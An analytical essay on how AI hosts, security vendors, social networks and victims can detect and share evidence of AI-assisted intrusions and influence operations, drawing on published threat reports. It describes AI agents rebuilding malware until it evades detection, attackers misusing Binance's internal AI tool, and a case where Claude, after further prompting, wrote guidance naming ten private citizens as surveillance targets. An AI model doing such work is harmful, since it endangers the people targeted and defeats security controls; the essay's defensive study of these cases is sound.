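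Microsoft could examine the malware on victims' devices and had found affected networks in several countries, but it could only infer how the attackers had written the code. It thought AI might have helped with one program because the comments were so consistent and detailed. A host with the coding session in its logs could see directly how the code was written.

Microsoft thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for their help, though neither report explains which company shared what with whom. The hotels and their guests were in a weaker position, since a guest's employer normally has no access to a hotel's network logs and the hotel may have outsourced its Wi-Fi.

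When a security product detected the group's malware, AI agents automatically changed and rebuilt it until it went undetected. Getting around a new detection rule would normally take attackers days. Microsoft could keep issuing new rules, while Anthropic could ban the accounts used to rebuild the malware. If a model's host bans such accounts, a security vendor's rules should last longer, at least until the group moves the work to another model.

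Repeated requests to make a program undetectable also seem like a good but inconclusive signal of misuse for the host. Consultants test whether a client's antivirus software can catch disguised malware, and honest programmers sometimes have to stop antivirus software from flagging their programs by mistake. The host would have a stronger case if the antivirus vendor confirmed that the same program had been found on a victim's machine.

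### A few hours to notice

Some criminals act so quickly that there is little time to exchange evidence. Anthropic disrupted several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. In one case, an affiliate went from first access to bulk theft within hours. In another, a single stolen developer credential led to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

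If a security team checks its alerts once a day, a three-hour intrusion that can begin at any time has only a one in eight chance of being under way during the check. Hiring better investigators would hardly change that. The company would need software that can act without waiting for a person, for instance by pausing an unusually large export or cancelling a credential that someone has started using from a new place.

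A host's automatic filters, too, can interrupt a three-hour theft only by blocking the session while it is under way. Logs kept for 30 days help an investigator reconstruct the theft afterward. If the affiliate is using a stolen API key, a warning to the key's owner may also arrive too late.

Preparation can take much longer and leave records elsewhere. One French-speaking affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for login details that developers had left inside by mistake. The future victims' networks had no record of this. The app stores might have noticed the downloads, although he used several sources and ten rented machines. The developers were better placed to prevent the harm because they could have searched their own apps before publishing.

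Criminals may also steal a company's data by breaking into a different company. Another affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. It then copied more than 2,100 sets of sign-in credentials from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Even a customer that monitored its own network perfectly could have no record of the theft from its supplier. It could still notice someone using the stolen credentials afterwards if the supplier told it which ones to cancel.

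### Binance's own AI tool

In October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the AI they used belonged to the victim. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, summarises the exchange's own account of what happened:

1. In June, an engineer who worked on Binance's wallets, the systems that hold its currency, downloaded a tampered programming tool. Binance detected the infection, replaced the computer and reset his passwords, but the attackers had already learned what he did and whom he worked with.
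2. In September, a false recruiter approached another engineer. After several interviews, including a video call with a supposed chief executive, the engineer downloaded a coding test that contained malware.
3. On 20 October, the attackers used that engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to gain control of systems belonging to two wallet developers.
4. On 29 October, they used stolen credentials to make the wallets pay out. They emptied five wallets of one currency within four minutes, then took others.

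The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it. By 3 November, investigators and other companies had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total.

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that Binance's own AI was the only new element in the hack. Segal says of the other steps, "None of it required a model." An AI company searching for the thieves' accounts might therefore have found nothing. If an outside host ran the model behind Binance's tool, the host's log would show requests from a genuine customer, sent through a genuine employee's computer.

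Binance was in a much better position. It knew each engineer's job and usual systems, and it presumably had, or could have kept, a log of the AI tool's actions. It also knew that someone had targeted the wallet team in June. It could have asked why one engineer's computer was using the tool to reach two colleagues' machines. The engineer might have had a good reason, but Binance had nine days in which it could have settled the question with a phone call.

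The second engineer may have been able to notice even earlier. Segal points out that anyone who suspects a coding test has a reason to keep quiet, because reporting it means telling an employer about a job search. Segal has no evidence that this happened at Binance. But a company could remove much of the problem by promising not to punish anyone who reports such a mistake. It could also have employees run unfamiliar code on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that they delete afterwards, which would limit the harm even if nobody became suspicious.

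Companies that give AI tools access to their systems should therefore treat those tools' logs as security records.

The table applies the procedure to the intrusions. Many entries are inferences from what each company would need to record.

| Event | Who can observe it | Who can stop it | What is missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker researches a target | Host, if the model's other work reveals the purpose. The target has only a weak signal from probes | Host, by refusing, but search engines and ordinary tools can do much of the work | Whether the target agreed to a test |
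| Attacker searches apps for login details | App stores, from mass downloads, or the host, if a model runs the search | App developers, by removing the details before publication | Downloads spread over many sources |
| Attacker builds malware and rebuilds it after detection | Host, from repeated requests to avoid security products. Security vendor, once a copy reaches a customer | Host, by banning the account, and vendor, by blocking each version | Tools built with a self-hosted model, and work that resembles a consultant's |
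| Hotel Wi-Fi redirects guests | Wi-Fi company, from changed settings. Security vendor, from malware on guests' devices | Wi-Fi company, by restoring the settings, and vendor, by blocking the malware | How the attackers got in, if the vendor has only the guests' devices |
| Attacker signs in and moves through a network | Target, from unusual connections. Host, if an agent does the work | Target, by cancelling credentials or isolating machines. Host can end only its model's part | Stolen logins that look normal, and intrusions that finish before anyone checks |
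| Data leaves in bulk | Whoever stores the data, from the volume | Whoever stores the data, by pausing the export | Thefts from a supplier, which its customers cannot see |
| Attacker writes a ransom note | Host, from the demand and the stolen figures in it | Nobody can undo the theft, but the host can warn the victim | Notes written without a hosted model |
| Attacker uses the victim's own AI tool | Victim, by comparing the tool's actions with the employee's job | Victim, by limiting what the tool can reach | Misuse that resembles the employee's normal work, and employees afraid to report a mistake |

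## Influence operations and the sharing of evidence between layers

An influence operation is an attempt to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind it. Someone might run a hundred social media accounts that appear to belong to ordinary voters and have them praise the same minister in the same week. Any of the posts could have come from a real voter, so a single post rarely reveals the operation.

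The evidence of an influence operation is usually split between two companies. If the operators write their posts with a hosted model, the host may have their instructions, such as a request for fifty posts in fifty different voices. The social network has the accounts that publish the posts and the readers' reactions. Anthropic says it loses visibility into an operation once the operation is live. After that, it relies on public posts, data from other companies and outside reporting to find out what happened.

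### Seventy invented newsrooms

In the case Anthropic calls GTG-54002, a customer used Claude to write and rewrite political news for about 70 websites that posed as local newsrooms. Anthropic traced the sites to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages under the names of invented journalists. Each site had a matching account on X, and more than 250 other fake accounts commented on the stories.

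The network had no consistent politics and rewrote the same story with opposite slants for different audiences, apparently to suit whoever was paying. Anthropic suspects that one or more customers had a stake in the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo, but could not identify them. Only 318 of the articles, less than 4%, were about Congo. Better evidence is that most of the fake accounts that followed the network in its first weeks had ties to Congo.

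Anthropic's record contained prompts that always specified the same format, with exact character limits and three or four internal links per article. An honest publisher with many websites might send similar prompts. Requests to slant one story in opposite directions are more suspicious, but Anthropic can't tell from them whether anyone read the results.

The operators registered the sites' web addresses from France within ten weeks in mid-2025 and ran all the sites from one installation on one hosting account. The hosting company could therefore have seen that 70 supposedly independent newsrooms belonged to one customer. Even an outsider could have noticed that the sites published almost identical articles about the Congo conflict within three minutes of each other on 11 September 2025. X could have noticed that most of the commenting accounts were created in June and July.

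Anthropic found little sign of real readers. It rated the operation Category Two on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation spreads, from one community on one platform (Category One) to the widest public impact (Category Six). Anthropic says it disrupted the network early, before it could build an audience. But its report covers disruptions from December 2025 onwards, so the ban came at least eleven weeks after the burst of identical articles. The network may have failed mainly because hardly anyone followed it.

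### A plan the model refused

In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help with a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister soon afterwards. The plan included negative comments from fake accounts and emails to Japanese politicians from invented foreign residents. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, according to OpenAI, the user returned and asked ChatGPT to polish a status report. The report matched most of the original plan and suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT.

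The status report mentioned a hashtag that translates as "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI's investigators searched for the hashtag and found it on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art-sharing site Pixiv from late October, next to memes on the plan's themes. Such an odd phrase is good evidence of a connection, because few people would invent it independently. But the investigators had the phrase only because the user wanted help editing the report. If he had written it without help, OpenAI would have known about the refused plan but not about what followed.

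The platforms seem to have noticed the campaign without OpenAI's help. According to the user's report, the platforms had taken down almost 200 of its accounts in the first few days. OpenAI therefore probably found only what was left, which almost nobody had viewed. The most popular meme on Pixiv had 108 views, and none of the YouTube videos had more than four.

Other claims could be checked only with the platforms' records. The user said operators had provoked a dissident, Hui Bo, into arguments on X and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. OpenAI could see that X had restricted Hui's account. Only X could find out who had complained and whether the complaints led to the restriction, but it might have thought they were genuine unless someone told it about the plan.

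### One batch, very different audiences

A host also can't tell from a post how many people will see it. In another case in the same OpenAI report, a user linked to Rybar, a Russian network with a large following on Telegram, generated seven posts from one prompt. OpenAI found six of them on X, each from a different account. The posts' view counts ranged from 57 to more than 150,000.

The accounts behind those two posts had more than 600,000 followers and 827 followers respectively. OpenAI concluded that the number of followers probably mattered more than the use of AI. This is plausible, but six posts are too few to separate the effect of follower count from that of other factors, such as the time of posting.

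X knew how far each post had spread, but the accounts had no declared connection to Rybar or to each other. OpenAI knew that one prompt had produced all six posts. If OpenAI sent X the six posts, X could connect the accounts and start with the one with the largest audience.

Operators can also reach a real publication's audience by placing articles in it. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes a Russian operation called "Dark Clark" and an Iranian one called "Bogus Bylines". *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the Iranian operators pitched articles to editors under the names of seven fake journalists. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles under those names at roughly a dozen outlets, one of which had almost two million Facebook followers. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians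 and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), OpenAI found that efforts to place false stories in established media appeared to reach more people than fake social media accounts did.

An editor may be the best person to stop such an article, because checking an author is much easier than recognising propaganda. In an earlier Russian operation, African news sites published articles by "Dr Manuel Godsin", who supposedly had a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI searched the university's library and Norway's national research database and found no record of him.

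The table applies the procedure to these operations, again with many inferred entries.

| Event | Who can observe it | Who can stop it | What is missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators plan a campaign | Host, if they ask its model for help | Host can refuse, but the campaign can go ahead without it | Plans made with a self-hosted model or none |
| Operators write posts in bulk | Host, from requests for many voices or opposite slants | Host, by banning the account | Operations that resemble a marketing agency's work |
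| Invented news sites go online | Web host, from many "independent" sites on one account | Web host, by closing the account | Sites spread over several web hosts |
| Fake accounts post and comment | Social network, from creation dates, timing and connections | Social network, by removing the accounts | Small networks, and who paid for them |
| A fake journalist pitches an article | Editor, by checking the author | Editor, by declining it | Sites that publish without review |
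| Operators report to their superiors | Host, if its model edits the report | Host can end its model's part, but only platforms can remove the posts | Whether the claims are true |

### How evidence moves between companies

Companies and researchers can bring the two halves together in several ways. The speeds in this table are estimates of what is feasible, except the speed for public reports, which is based loosely on the dates of the cases above.

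| Channel | What passes | How fast | Main legal limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tips from outside researchers | A name, an organisation or a suspicious pattern | Within a day, after perhaps months of research | Privacy law limits what the company can tell the researcher in return |
| Indicators sent to other firms | Web addresses, account names, server identifiers | Minutes to days | Privacy law on personal data and private messages |
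| Industry groups | Indicators and methods, for all members | Days to weeks | Competition law as well as privacy law |
| Referrals to authorities | Account details and evidence of a possible crime | Hours in an emergency, otherwise days or weeks | Rules on giving users' data to governments |
| Public reports | Selected findings | Four months to a year | Privacy and defamation law |

#### Tips

A host can learn from a tip which account to examine. A Russian-speaking user in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, used Claude to produce content for a radio station, Radio Lengo Songo. The user told Claude to work pro-Russian and anti-French talking points into the stories. The user also had Claude write staff contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and score employees' articles. Most of the stories read like the work of an ordinary local journalist.

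Anthropic first identified the operation after a tip from All Eyes On Wagner, a research project that investigates the Russian mercenary organisation Wagner. The project had reported that Wagner created and funded the station in 2017. The researchers presumably could not see anyone writing the station's scripts. Anthropic had the scripts but apparently had no reason to suspect their author until the tip.

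The station broadcast every day. Anthropic needed outsiders to find the operation, which it rated Category Four, higher than any other influence operation it rated in that report.

Companies also send each other tips. OpenAI told Anthropic about someone in Kenya who had returned to ChatGPT after earlier misuse. Anthropic then found an account that used Claude to write political tweets in batches of exactly 50, worded to look like spontaneous public comments. Meta, which can see who manages a Facebook page, gave OpenAI the lead that exposed the fictitious Dr Godsin.

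#### Indicators and privacy

An indicator works best if the recipient can search for it directly. Anthropic published the identifier of the deployment behind the 70 news sites, along with a sample of their addresses. With the identifier, the company hosting the sites could find all of them at once, including any that Anthropic had missed. The identifier also reveals very little about any person.

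Article text is less reliable for matching. Operators in two of OpenAI's cases had removed the long dashes that can make writing look AI-generated, and even one such edit defeats matching by hash. Looser matching would catch the edited copies, but it would also catch honest people quoting them. Signed provenance data wouldn't help, because it isn't copied along with the text.

Account names are easy to search for but raise privacy problems. Under European law they are usually personal data, so a company needs a legal basis for sharing them and should share only what it needs to. A list of accounts that promote a party may also reveal political opinions, which the law protects more strictly. Some of those accounts may belong to real supporters who happened to repeat a slogan.

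In the United States, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally bars communications providers from voluntarily disclosing the content of users' messages, with exceptions that include protecting the provider's own service and responding to emergencies that threaten someone's life. How the Act applies to chatbot conversations is debatable, but a company can often avoid the question by sharing less than a conversation. For instance, a platform would have needed only the hashtag to find the campaign against Takaichi.

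#### Industry groups and competition

Ten companies that exchange indicators through separate agreements need 45 of them, one for each pair. An industry group can replace these with one set of rules. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, announced such an agreement in 2025 for threats specific to advanced AI. The agreement connects several AI hosts, but it covers social networks only where a member owns one.

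Competition law bars rivals from using a safety group to exchange prices or sales plans, and a joint decision to refuse a customer could look like an illegal boycott. American competition authorities said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise competition concerns. Influence operations are not always cyber threats, so companies are less certain about sharing information on them.

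It is safer for each company to investigate a tip and make its own decision, as Anthropic did in Kenya. This also protects honest customers. If ten companies banned everyone on a shared list without checking, one false positive could lock someone out of all ten.

#### Authorities

Unlike companies, governments can impose sanctions or order a web host to reveal who paid for a site. OpenAI shared information about both "false front" operations with the relevant authorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

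Choosing the authority can be difficult. The radio operation in Bangui supported the local government, which would have had little reason to stop it. In China, the suspect was connected to the police. Even where a government wants to help, much of the content may be lawful, and American officials who pressure a platform to remove lawful speech risk violating the Constitution.

#### Public reports

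A public report is usually too slow to stop a campaign. OpenAI published the Takaichi case in February 2026, about four months after ChatGPT refused the plan. But a report can reach people the company would never have contacted, and they can check it.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) announced a ban on accounts that had promoted the International Burke Institute, which calls itself an "expert community". Reporters from Fortune (2026) contacted a woman listed on its website as an author, who had not known the site was using her name. They also found listed experts who had died before the institute's founding. The institute rejected the claim that it was not a legitimate think tank, but readers could weigh its denial against evidence that didn't come from OpenAI.

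OpenAI made such checks harder in the Iranian case by not naming the publications, as Antoniuk notes. Journalists identified some of them anyway. NPR reports that NBC News found at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors in the Middle East Monitor, which later removed the author pages. If OpenAI had named the outlets, their readers could have learned sooner that the authors were invented.

### Threat reports as evidence

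These reports are good evidence that a kind of misuse exists, but poor evidence of how common it is, because companies pick notable cases such as the dating apps. A company may also have a commercial interest in a case.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes Chinese accounts that blamed AI data centres for rising electricity bills, and a related network that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. OpenAI depends on data centres and was a target, so it had reasons to publicise the case. But it acknowledged that the public was already worried about energy prices, and gave the activity the lowest rating on the Breakout Scale. The case doesn't show how much of the opposition to data centres is fake, and it would be wrong to use it to dismiss genuine critics.

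Hosts also depend heavily on what operators write about their own operations. The Russians behind "Dark Clark" used ChatGPT mainly to write reports for their superiors, and OpenAI found that they had claimed credit for events they did not cause. In a Malaysian case, the operators' own software showed millions of views, which Anthropic could not verify. Like Date Bait's daily reports, such records are better evidence of an operation's aims than of its results.

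One of the Russians' claims did have outside support. They said they had impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. A Peruvian news outlet reported on one such event. A Polish report about the event then prompted a member of the European Parliament to suggest banning entry to people who professed support for Bandera. OpenAI rated the operation Category Five, the first it had disrupted at that level.

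The number of banned accounts is a poor measure of the number of operations. One person in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news, which could count as 29 bans or one case. Banned operators may also return. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes a Russian operation that tried to use OpenAI's models again a year after the company exposed it. The operators also made videos with other companies' AI tools, so OpenAI's bans could have stopped only part of their work.

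Companies seldom publish what they missed. Anthropic, however, admits that its safeguards worked unevenly in a Chinese surveillance case. Claude refused to produce a report on suppressing unrest, but after further prompting it wrote guidance that named ten private citizens as targets. The admission is useful, though one failure doesn't show how often further prompting overcomes Claude's refusals.

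### Figures worth publishing

Companies could estimate how many influence operations they miss by comparing lists of the ones they find. Suppose Anthropic finds 40 operations in a year, and social networks independently find 30 that used Claude. If 12 operations are on both lists, Anthropic found 40% of the networks' cases. If it found the same share of all operations that used Claude, there were about 100 in total. Together, the companies found 58 of them and missed about 42.

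Biologists use the same method to estimate the size of an animal population. It assumes that operations on one list are no more likely than the rest to appear on the other. But careless operators are probably easier for everyone to catch, which would make the overlap too large and the estimate of missed operations too low. Tips would have the same effect, so each company would have to record what it had found before exchanging tips. Anthropic would also need to check the networks' cases quickly, because it may delete the text that shows whether an operation used Claude.

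For each operation, a host could publish four dates: the first harmful request, the first detection, the ban, and the first warning to another company. It could also publish how it found the first account. Anthropic's report covers nine influence operations, and the investigations of two began with tips from outsiders, but readers have to count these themselves. They can't work out how long most of the operations ran before anyone noticed.

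Hosts should also publish how many accounts they restored after an appeal. The Kenyan operator used the same template to advertise shops, so a rule aimed at political tweets in batches of 50 could easily flag an honest marketing agency. Appeals would reveal only some of these mistakes, because many customers would switch to another model instead of appealing.

The companies that receive indicators have the rest of the results. If Anthropic sends X a list of 300 accounts, X could report how many it had already removed, how many it removed because of the list, and how many turned out to belong to real people.
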